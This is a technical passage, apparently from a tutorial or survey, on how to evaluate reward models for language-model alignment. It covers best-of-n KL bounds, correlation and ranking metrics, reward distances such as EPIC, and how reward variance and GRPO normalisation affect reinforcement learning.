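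OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL of around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to match it. This seems to conflict with Frick and colleagues' remark that drawing 32 responses gives KL shifts very similar to those of PPO. The formula gives 2.5 nats for 32 responses, so the remark can hold only for fairly light training. Even then the comparison is rough, because Gao and colleagues found that equal KL does not mean equal optimisation in the two methods.

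The formula is also only an upper bound on the KL, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although papers often present it as exact. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n always returns the better output, so the KL can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws. The formula gives 2.50 for n = 32 and keeps growing with n.

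The formula is close to exact when the policy is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n draws. More precisely, n² times the probability of the most likely response should be far below 1. Long free-form answers often meet this condition, but one-word answers often don't.

### Curated lists and samples from one policy

Researchers use "best-of-k" or "best-of-n" for two kinds of test. In a curated list, the benchmark's builders choose the candidates, usually one correct response and several wrong ones, which may come from different language models. Most of Malik and colleagues' benchmark works this way. In the other kind, which Frick and colleagues use for correctness, researchers sample many responses from one policy and label each one.

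To measure what best-of-n sampling would do for a policy, the candidates must be sampled from that policy. In a curated list, the builders fix how many responses are correct. A reward model that scores 78% on curated lists of four will not necessarily find a correct answer for 78% of prompts when four responses are sampled from a policy, because those samples may all be wrong or all be right. The KL values above also don't apply to curated lists, because the candidates aren't random draws from a single policy.

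The candidates in curated lists can also differ in ways that have little to do with quality. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour responses written by the language model they were built from. This can change which response is chosen when several models wrote the candidates, but matters less when one policy wrote them all. They also found that factual errors were harder to catch when they occurred naturally than when a model was told to insert them. A reward model may therefore do better on a list with planted errors than on a policy's own mistakes.

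Samples from one policy usually need some selection too. Frick and colleagues drop prompts for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the 32 responses are correct, with a few exceptions, so the height of their curves doesn't match the policy's accuracy on the full set of problems. A perfect chooser would get 100% at k = 32, because every remaining prompt has at least one correct response. The limit is lower at smaller k. If 4 of the 32 responses are correct, a random set of four includes a correct one only 43% of the time, so no reward model can do better than that on such a prompt at k = 4.

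### The cost for judge models

A scalar reward model handles a long list easily because it scores each response only once. A judge model that compares responses has no equally simple way to pick the best one, and each available method has a drawback.

A judge can read all the candidates at once, which takes a single call but a long input. Malik and colleagues do this with four candidates, while Frick and colleagues considered 32 impractical and compared pairs instead. A judge can also compare every pair, which takes 6 comparisons for four candidates and 496 for 32, but there may still be no winner because its preferences can form a cycle. The rule in *RMB* needs only one comparison per loser, but it doesn't work for choosing among new responses because it requires knowing in advance which response should win.

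The remaining option is to rate each response separately, which takes one call per candidate. Malik and colleagues tried this with a scale from 1 to 10 and found that judge models often gave several candidates the same rating. When the correct response ties for first place, the judge gets half credit for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. A judge that rated everything 7 would get 25%, the same as guessing. For each judge model, they report the better result from reading all four responses at once or rating them separately. This gives judge models a small advantage over scalar reward models, which can be tested in only one way.

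## Does correlation with graded gold scores say more than accuracy?

Accuracy requires only a label for which response is better. When each response has a graded gold score, like the 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2 in the running example, we can also measure how closely a reward model's scores follow the gold scores. Three correlation coefficients are common, and all range from −1 to 1.

Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

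ρ = Σ (rᵢ − r̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) / √( Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² · Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)² )

Here rᵢ is the reward model's score for response i, gᵢ is its gold score, and r̄ and ḡ are the averages. Spearman's coefficient is the same calculation with ranks in place of scores. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs.

The table also includes two measures explained further down, NDCG and the area under the ROC curve.

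| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.995 | 0.88 | 0.53 | −0.06 |
| Spearman | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Kendall | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| NDCG | 1 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| ROC area, if A, B and C are correct | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 90% | 70% | 60% |

M1 does well on every row because none of these measures depends on how wide the range of scores is.

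### Kendall counts pairs, Pearson weighs them

If there are no ties, every pair is either right or wrong. With a pairwise accuracy of a over all pairs,

Kendall = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

M3's accuracy of 70% therefore becomes 0.4. Someone who already knows the accuracy over all pairs learns nothing from Kendall's coefficient.

Pearson's coefficient does add information beyond accuracy. Its numerator is proportional to the sum of (rᵢ − rⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ) over all pairs, so pairs with larger gaps count for more. M4's six correct pairs contribute 32 to this sum and its four wrong pairs contribute −37. The coefficient is slightly negative, even though most pairs are right, because all four mistakes come from M4 giving its top score to the worst response.

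The weights also depend on the gaps between the reward model's own scores, and this can be misleading. Raising M3's score for A from 5 to 100 would lift its Pearson coefficient from 0.53 to 0.70 without changing the order of any pair.

M2 has higher Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations than M3, but M3 gives its highest score to the best of the five responses and M2 doesn't. The correlations average over the whole list, while best-of-n depends on which response scores highest.

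### Measures that favour the top of the list

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) comes from research on search engines. *Personalized RewardBench* uses a version that gives the best of k items a relevance of k, the next k − 1, and so on down to 1. An item with relevance v at position p in the predicted ranking adds (2^v − 1) / log₂(p + 1) to the total. NDCG is this total divided by the total for the ideal ranking.

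With five responses, the numerators are 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, so the position of the best response affects the score most. M3 scores 0.99 and M2 scores 0.87, the same order as in best-of-5.

M4's 0.71 is slightly below the 0.74 that a random order would average, and even a fully reversed order would get 0.54. High chance scores also affect the comparison of reward model rankings in *Personalized RewardBench*. A random order of its six reward models averages 0.70, so the rival benchmarks' 0.66 and 0.70 are about what chance would give.

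The formula also explains why that benchmark's own ranking scored 0.92 by NDCG but only 0.26 by Spearman. The ranking correctly put internlm2-7b-reward first, which alone supplies two-thirds of the ideal total. It also put internlm2-1_8b-reward last, although that model came second in the best-of-n test. This mistake lowers NDCG only slightly but accounts for most of the loss in Spearman's coefficient.

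Another option is a weighted Kendall coefficient. *Personalized RewardBench* gives each pair a weight of 1/(i + j + 2), where i and j are the items' positions in one of the two rankings, counted from zero. The choice of ranking can change the coefficient a lot. M4 gets 0.41 with positions from the gold ranking, where E is last, and −0.03 with positions from its own ranking, where E is first. M2 and M3 get 0.64 and 0.59 either way. For best-of-n, it is better to take the positions from the reward model's own ranking, because best-of-n chooses from the top of that ranking.

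### When answers are only right or wrong

In mathematics and programming, the gold score is often 1 or 0. The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is then the chance that the reward model scores a random correct response higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Within a single prompt, this is pairwise accuracy over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect response.

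Pooling responses from many prompts changes what the area under the ROC curve measures. Frick and colleagues first rescale the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, then compute a single area over all the responses. Rescaling makes the prompts more comparable, but a reward model that ranks the responses to every prompt perfectly can still get an area below 1. Suppose one prompt has one correct response out of five, another has four, and both sets of rescaled scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Even if the model ranks both sets perfectly, the area is only 0.82, because some correct responses to the second prompt score below incorrect responses to the first.

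### Converting one into the other

If the reward model's scores and the gold scores for a prompt follow a joint normal distribution, Pearson's coefficient ρ determines pairwise accuracy. The differences between two random responses, in reward and in gold score, then have the same correlation ρ, and the chance that both differences have the same sign is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

| Pairwise accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
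|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's ρ | 0 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Correlation gives no more information than accuracy in this case, but it is easy to interpret. If the correlation is ρ, best-of-n selection with the reward model raises the average gold score by ρ times as much as a perfect chooser would, for any n. A reward model with 67% accuracy has a ρ of 0.5, so it achieves half of the possible gain.

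The assumption of joint normality fails when errors concentrate at the top of the score range. The formula predicts an accuracy of 48% from M4's Pearson coefficient, but the true accuracy is 60%. Joint normality also implies that a best-of-k curve never turns down when ρ is positive, but M2's curve does, as do some curves from real reward models. A large gap between the measured accuracy and the accuracy predicted from the correlation is a reason to look for extreme errors.

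### Within a prompt, across prompts, or across models

A correlation over responses to many prompts can be high simply because the reward model gives higher scores to responses to easier prompts, even if it ranks the responses to each prompt badly. Suppose an easy prompt has three responses with gold scores of 7, 8 and 9, and a hard one has three with 1, 2 and 3. A reward model scores the first three 9, 8 and 7, and the other three 3, 2 and 1. Across all six responses the Pearson correlation is 0.86, but within each prompt it is −1, and best-of-3 would choose the worst response both times.

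A reward model may rank the responses to each prompt perfectly and still have a low correlation with gold scores across prompts. Bradley-Terry training compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't fix the level of one prompt's scores relative to another's.

Only score differences between responses to the same prompt matter for selection and for the reinforcement learning objective, since adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores favours no response over another. It is therefore safest to compute the coefficient for each prompt and then average across prompts. This requires several graded responses per prompt, because with only two, each of the three coefficients can only be 1 or −1, and its average across prompts is again 2a − 1, where a is pairwise accuracy.

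Correlation across whole language models is even further removed from best-of-k selection. Frick and colleagues compare rankings of 20 language models, and also compute the Pearson correlation between the models' win rates against each other according to the reward model and those according to the voters.

Random errors largely cancel in such averages. Suppose voters prefer language model X to Y on 65% of prompts, and a reward model gets each comparison wrong 30% of the time. It will prefer X on about 56% of prompts, which is enough to rank X above Y if there are many prompts. This may be one reason these coefficients failed to predict the votes for the trained policies.

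### Where graded gold scores come from

People can rate responses directly, but the ratings often have little detail. For *Personalized RewardBench*, five annotators divided up 2,830 pairs and rated each response from 1 to 5 on how well it met the user's personal criteria. Across three subject areas, the chosen responses averaged 4.84 to 4.93 and the rejected ones 1.44 to 1.49. Ratings this far apart form two clusters, so a correlation with them adds little information beyond the "chosen" and "rejected" labels.

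Individual raters also differ in strictness and make errors, which lowers the highest correlation a reward model can reach. If 60% of the variance in ratings reflects real quality and the rest is random, even a perfect reward model would have an expected correlation of about √0.6, or 0.77.

A judge model can instead score responses against a written list of criteria. *Personalized RewardBench* used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for this and checked it against the human ratings. The judge and the human raters agreed on which response was better, counting ties, in 97.5% of pairs. But on a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the chosen and rejected responses averages of 0.97 and 0.12, while the judge gave them 0.86 and 0.39, a gap little more than half as large. Agreement about which response is better is therefore weak evidence that a judge's grades are right.

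The third source of gold scores is a gold reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It can grade any number of responses consistently and cheaply. But if it overrates long responses, a reward model trained on its labels will probably do the same, and the correlation between their scores will stay high.

### Distances between reward functions

Researchers in robotics and control faced a related problem before reward models for language became common. Their reward functions usually score each step, in which an action a takes the system from state s to state s′. Two such functions can give the same steps very different scores and still make the same behaviour optimal.

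One reason is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. Φ assigns a number to every state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Leaving a state cancels the bonus for entering it, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such differences. It first converts each reward function R to a standard form:

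C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. The added terms cancel any shaping or constant shift. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of steps and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

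When a reward model scores only complete responses, there are no later steps, so the conversion only subtracts each prompt's average score and a constant. EPIC then becomes a form of within-prompt correlation. In the running example, the EPIC distances from gold are 0.05, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.73.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a simulated maze. They measured each reward function's distance from the gold reward, once on steps from random movement and once on steps from a mixture of random and expert movement. They then trained policies with the reward functions and measured the gold reward those policies earned.

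| Reward function | Distance, random steps | Distance, mixed steps | Gold reward of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | about 0 | about 0 | −5.2 |
| Learned from gold scores | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

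The distances separate the good reward functions from the bad ones except for Mirage, which the researchers designed to defeat the test. Mirage matches the gold reward except near a distant decoy, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches the decoy, so Mirage's measured distance from gold is smaller than that of any learned function. The mixed steps reach the decoy often enough to reveal the flaw.

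Their theorem has the same weakness. It bounds how much gold reward a policy loses by optimising the wrong function, but the bound grows with a factor K, which measures how much more often a step occurs under the optimised policies than in the test. If the test almost never covers the steps those policies take, K is so large that the bound is useless.

Later work has questioned other parts of EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that the conversion evaluates a learned reward function outside its training distribution, where its values may be inaccurate. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on the loss as a share of the difference between the best and worst achievable returns. In small random environments, EPIC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.78, against 0.86 for their own distance. Changing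 how EPIC's second stage measured size and distance made a bigger difference, reducing its correlation to 0.05.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends reward distances when gold rewards are available, because they don't require training a policy. The evidence that they predict the trained policy's performance is mixed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares reward functions written over several rounds for robotics and control tasks. The Spearman correlation between EPIC distance from a reference reward and the trained policy's benchmark score was −0.08 on one group of tasks and +0.08 on the other. The candidates were all much closer to the reference than random rewards were, so the distance may still identify very bad reward functions while failing to rank reasonable ones.

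### Squared error and pairwise error in best-of-n

Mean squared error, another way to compare the two sets of scores, depends on their scale, which does not affect best-of-n selection. M1 orders every pair correctly but has the largest mean squared error of the four reward models, 31.6 compared with 8.6 for M2.

The choice between squared and pairwise error changes what theorists can prove about best-of-n. Huang and colleagues (2025) assumed a small squared error and found best-of-n suboptimal for expected gold reward. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead assume a small pairwise error. Apart from the treatment of ties, this error is one minus pairwise accuracy on the policy's own responses. They also replace expected gold reward with the win rate, the chance that the selected response beats a random one from the original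 policy.

Squared error and pairwise error don't limit each other. M1 shows that squared error can be large when pairwise error is zero. Conversely, if 10% of responses are excellent and the rest are nearly equal to each other in quality, a tiny amount of noise in the scores can scramble the order of the rest. Sriraman and Block show that pairwise error can then stay above 20% even as squared error shrinks towards zero.

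They state that under the Bradley-Terry model, the tightest relationship between the two errors scales exponentially with the largest possible reward, as does the number of labels needed to learn the scores. Fisher information, which measures how much a label reveals about the size of a gap, helps explain the growth in labels. For a gap of d, one label provides σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which shrinks roughly as e^(−d).

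| True gap in score | Chance that one label picks the better response | Labels needed to estimate the gap to within about 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5 |
| 2 | 88% | 10 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

The last column gives the number of labels needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 1. At a gap of 10, a single label almost certainly shows the correct order, but estimating the size of the gap takes thousands. A reward model trained on preferences can therefore have a very small pairwise error and a large squared error, so a guarantee that requires a small squared error may not apply to it.

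With pairwise error ε, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n's win rate falls short of a comparison policy's by at most a constant times

n · ε · log(1/ε) + (a term for how rarely the original policy writes the comparison policy's responses)

The first term grows with n because best-of-n can return a response up to n times as often as the policy writes it, so it can magnify an error up to n times. The second term shrinks as n grows. If n is chosen well, best-of-n does as well in the worst case as any other method of sampling and scoring, up to a logarithmic factor.

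For current reward models, the theorem is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee. A pairwise accuracy of 80% means an ε of 0.2, so the bound n · ε reaches 1 at five samples. A win rate can't fall short by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for five or more samples.

The result also doesn't carry over to expected gold reward. Sriraman and Block prove that if gold scores have no limit, the loss in expected gold reward can be arbitrarily large, however small the pairwise error is. Suppose one response in 1,000 is disastrous, with a gold score of −1,000, and a reward model ranks it first but orders everything else correctly. Its pairwise accuracy is 99.8%, but best-of-100 would choose a disastrous response for 9.5% of prompts, lowering the win rate by about 9 points and the average gold score by about 95.

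## What do reward margins and reward variance add?

M1 has done best, or tied for best, on nearly every metric so far, but the highest score it gives is only 0.04 above the lowest. Gaps this small don't hurt best-of-n sampling, but they can greatly hurt reinforcement learning, where the gaps between scores determine how strongly each update changes the policy.

A reward margin is the difference between the scores a reward model gives to two responses to the same prompt. M1's margin between A and E is 0.04, and M2's is 3. For a labeled pair, the margin is usually the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The margin is then positive if the model ranks the pair correctly and negative if it makes a mistake, and pairwise accuracy uses only this sign.

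### Putting margins on a common scale

A margin of 3 from one reward model may mean less than a margin of 0.5 from another, because subtracting one score from another removes the arbitrary zero point but not the scale. The training loss keeps falling as a correct margin grows, so the final scale depends partly on how long training runs and how consistent the labels are. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a margin into a probability, but that helps only if the probability is accurate.

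To compare margins, researchers first normalise the scores over a dataset. Razin and colleagues sampled ten responses from the initial policy to each of 500 prompts. They computed the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's 5,000 scores, then subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation during training and evaluation.

Normalising over many prompts matters because normalising M1 on only the five responses to one prompt would make its scores spread as widely as M2's, hiding the difference in spread. After normalisation over 500 prompts, a reward model can still give nearly the same score to all the responses on some prompts.

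### Reward variance

Reward variance is the spread of a reward model's scores over the responses that the policy is likely to give to one prompt:

Var(r) = E[ ( r(x, y) − r̄(x) )² ]

Here y is a response from the policy and r̄(x) is the average score of such responses. An equivalent formula uses margins:

Var(r) = ½ · E[ ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )² ]

where y and y′ are two independent draws from the policy. To see why, write each score as the average plus a deviation. The averages cancel in the difference, and the product of the two deviations averages zero, which leaves two squared deviations, each with an average equal to the variance. Reward variance is therefore half the mean squared margin between two on-policy responses.

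Suppose the policy writes responses A to E equally often. Two draws give 25 equally likely combinations, including five in which the same response comes up twice. M2's squared margins average 4 over the 25, and its reward variance is half that, 2.0. M3 and M4 use the same five scores in a different order, so their reward variance is also 2.0. M1's reward variance is 0.0002, ten thousand times smaller.

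These figures depend on that policy as well as on the reward models. If the policy produced only A and E, half the time each, M2's variance would be 2.25 and M3's would be 1. If it produced only B and C, again half the time each, M2's variance would be 1 and M3's would be 2.25.

Normalisation also affects how to read a reward variance. Dividing the scores by their overall standard deviation makes their total variance 1. This total is the sum of the variance between responses to the same prompt and the variance between the prompts' averages. Average reward variance is the first part, so after this normalisation it is the share of the total that lies within prompts. For the gold reward in Razin and colleagues' main experiment it was 0.256, so about three-quarters of the variation in gold scores was between prompts and gave no signal for training the policy to favour one response over another.

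### From spread to training speed

The effect of spread on training is easiest to see in a policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. Theorists call this a tabular policy. The gradient of the expected score with respect to response i's number is

πᵢ · ( rᵢ − r̄ )

where πᵢ is the response's probability. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, every one of these terms is close to zero and the policy hardly moves. The KL penalty has no effect on the first step, because the policy starts out identical to the reference.

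A small step along this gradient changes the average gold score at a rate of

Σ πᵢ² · ( rᵢ − r̄ ) · ( gᵢ − ḡ )

When all responses are equally likely, the initial gain is proportional to the covariance between the reward model's scores and the gold scores. This covariance is Pearson's coefficient multiplied by the two standard deviations, so the initial gain depends on both how well the scores agree and how much they vary.

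| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Average margin, better response minus worse | 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Reward variance | 0.0002 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Initial rate of gold gain | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Average gold score after unlimited training, λ = 0.05 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

M1 starts almost 90 times more slowly than M2. M4 has as much variance as M2 but begins by making the responses slightly worse.

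The last row uses the exact solution of the reinforcement learning objective, in which each response's final probability is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/λ). The average gold score starts at 5.6. With M1 it rises to at most 6.3, because A's lead of 0.04 over E is small compared with the KL penalty. With M3 it rises to 9, even though M3 ranks three pairs in ten incorrectly. Small margins can limit the final policy as well as slow its progress. Cutting λ to 0.005 would raise the average with M1 to 8.7, but λ applies to every prompt, including those where the margins are already wide.

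### What Razin and colleagues prove

Language models also get their probabilities from a softmax, one token at a time. Earlier work had shown that their gradient shrinks towards zero as reward variance does. That result covers only a single moment, and the gradient might still grow quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink too. They conclude that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

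constant × ( average reward variance over the training prompts )^(−1/3)

The bound holds for both the reward model's own score and the gold reward. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time by a factor of 10. For tabular policies, the proof gives a power of −1/2, so reducing the variance by a factor of 100 is enough for the same increase.

The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. Calculating it involves dividing by eight times the square of that maximum length, or about 2 million for 512 tokens, so the bound describes how training time scales but can't predict the number of steps. The bound is also only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

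Their second theorem shows that, for any initial policy, some perfectly accurate reward model raises the gold reward as slowly as one likes, because it can rank every response correctly while keeping the scores arbitrarily close together. Some very inaccurate reward model also raises the gold reward quickly, by giving one good response a score of 1 and the rest scores near 0, in the wrong order. In the running example, a reward model that favoured A and ranked the other four backwards would have an accuracy of 40%, and with millions of possible responses its accuracy would be close to 0. The time it takes grows in proportion to 1/π, where π is the initial probability of the favoured response, so the gold reward rises quickly only if the policy already writes that response fairly often.

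The full version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracy values. Training with a reward model can be fast or slow whether its accuracy is 90% or 60%. The theorem does not imply that accurate reward models are worse in general.

The third theorem shows that the better reward model can depend on the initial policy. The proof uses two good responses and two reward models, each of which gives 1 to a different good response and −1 to everything else. If a policy often produces the first response and almost never the second, only the first reward model gives its outputs much reward variance, so that model is the better choice. The second reward model is better for a policy that usually produces the second response instead. Razin and colleagues give both kinds of policy the same initial gold reward, so differences in ability don't explain the result.

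All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and the last two also assume a tabular policy. Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples.

### A perfectly accurate reward model that trains slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They relabeled about 33,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset with ArmoRM and kept another 8,284 prompts for reinforcement learning.

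They trained five reward models, with 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the training pairs on-policy, meaning sampled from the initial policy. The remaining pairs were UltraFeedback's own, which other language models had written. A sixth reward model was the gold reward itself with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. It still ranks everything correctly but offers almost nothing to learn from on those prompts.

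The training algorithm was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average score of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's score. With two responses per prompt, as here, the difference is the reward margin.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Place by gold gain after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
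| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Flattened gold | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

The ranks in the last column are deduced from the published rank correlations, which are consistent with only one order. An epoch in this set-up covers half of the training prompts.

Across the six reward models, the Pearson correlation with the gold gain was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. It was 0.94 for the average of variance and accuracy. The covariance formula gives a reason to expect the combination to correlate most strongly, since gold gain requires both spread in the rewards and agreement with the gold reward.

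These coefficients are weaker evidence than they look. With six points, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The contrast between variance and on-policy accuracy also comes entirely from the flattened model, which the researchers built to have high on-policy accuracy but low variance. The five trained reward models rank in the same order on both measures, so among them each measure has a rank correlation of 0.6 with gold gain. The flattened model also beat the reward model trained only on other models' responses, which had almost three times its variance.

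Repeating the experiment on the smaller Pythia-1B gave weaker results for variance:

| Set-up | Variance and gain in own score | Variance and gold gain | On-policy accuracy and gold gain | Variance with accuracy, and gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward model | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
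| Pythia-1B, different initial training data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Variance is a much better predictor of how fast a reward model's own score will rise than of the gold gain. In the last row, normalisation gave every reward model the same average variance during training, but the correlations use the variances from the original scale. Average variance in training therefore can't explain the differences between those runs. The remaining correlation must have another cause, perhaps how unevenly each model's variance is spread over the prompts.

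Razin and colleagues also trained the policy directly on the gold reward. Its variance was only 0.256, lower than that of any of the five trained reward models, and for the first couple of epochs, training on one of those models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. This advantage disappeared in longer runs, where the gold reward levelled off sooner with an imperfect reward model and sometimes fell, which is overoptimisation. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy.

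### On-policy and off-policy accuracy

In the experiment with Pythia-2.8B, reward models with higher on-policy accuracy generally had lower accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. Training on the policy's own responses raised on-policy accuracy from 58.7% to 66.0% and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses from 76.2% to 63.0%. A developer who compared the five reward models on other models' responses, as most benchmarks do, would choose the one that came last in gold gain.

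Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy were poor choices for training and tended to cause overoptimisation. The practical remedy is to sample responses from the policy to be trained and label them using human judgements or a gold reward. This costs more than running a public benchmark, and the labels go out of date as training changes the policy.

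### High variance in the wrong direction

Razin and colleagues then tried four public reward models, again after normalising their scores. The results for Pythia-2.8B were:

| Reward model | On-policy accuracy | Reward variance | Gain in own score | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 72.0% | 0.419 | 0.331 | 0.140 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5% | 0.518 | 0.288 | 0.167 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.1% | 0.527 | 0.384 | 0.131 |
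| RM-Gemma-2B | 64.3% | 0.540 | 0.583 | 0.094 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and the largest gain in its own score, but the smallest gain in gold reward. It had the highest variance for all six initial policies in these experiments and never produced the largest gold gain. The most accurate reward model didn't reliably produce the largest gold gain either.

The best reward model changed with the policy, as the third theorem allows. Of the reward models tested, RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest gain in gold reward for a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B (0.320) and the smallest for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (0.097). Its accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses was 86.0% in both cases, because that test doesn't involve the policy.

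None of this affects best-of-n sampling. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for that method, so the flattened model would select responses as well as the gold reward does, even though it is a poor choice for reinforcement learning.

### Does dividing by the standard deviation solve the problem?

Multiplying all the scores by a large constant increases their variance but may not help training. Razin and colleagues warn that when the true gradient is small, noise may dominate an estimate from a few samples, and multiplication enlarges the noise along with the gradient. In their preliminary experiments, scaling didn't change the trends. They suggest other approaches, such as training reward models to produce wider margins.

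For each prompt, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response. If the group is A to E, M1's advantages run from 1.4 for A to −1.4 for E, and M2's from 1.4 for B to −1.4 for E. The rescaling removes the effect of M1's narrow range, so its better ordering is what matters for training.

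*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, proves that multiplying a group's scores by any positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the advantages unchanged as long as the scores are not all equal. Implementations usually add a small constant ε to the standard deviation σ to avoid dividing by zero, so the scale of the scores affects the advantages again once σ is no longer much larger than ε.

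With two responses per prompt, division removes even more information, leaving only the sign of the difference between the two scores (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026). RLOO would use the margin itself. Apart from any KL penalty, the update in two-response GRPO depends only on whether the reward model ranks the pair correctly, so on-policy pairwise accuracy becomes much more relevant.

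Division can't create a signal when a group's scores are identical. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes the common case in which every response is correct and scores 1, so the group gives no useful advantage. Scores also tie in most groups when a policy almost never writes the response that a reward model favours, as in the third theorem. If that response has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it appears in only 0.8% of groups of eight. In the other groups, the scores are tied and the policy learns nothing.

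Variance still has some effect in groups without ties. For scores of 0 and 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the average GRPO update is proportional to σ. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would be proportional to σ². σ is 0.10 for a prompt with 1% correct responses and 0.50 for a prompt with 50%. Other things being equal, the first prompt gets a fifth of the second's update with the division and a twenty-fifth without it. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, has the same advantages as RLOO up to a constant, so variance has its full effect.

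The division can also amplify noise. Suppose seven of eight responses have the same score and the eighth is very slightly higher. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* calculates that the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, exactly as if it were the only correct answer. If the tiny lead is noise, the policy still gets a full-sized update from it. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids this because groups with little variance get small updates, but it would also keep the updates from M1's correct distinctions small. Which method is better depends on whether the reward model's small margins are usually right.

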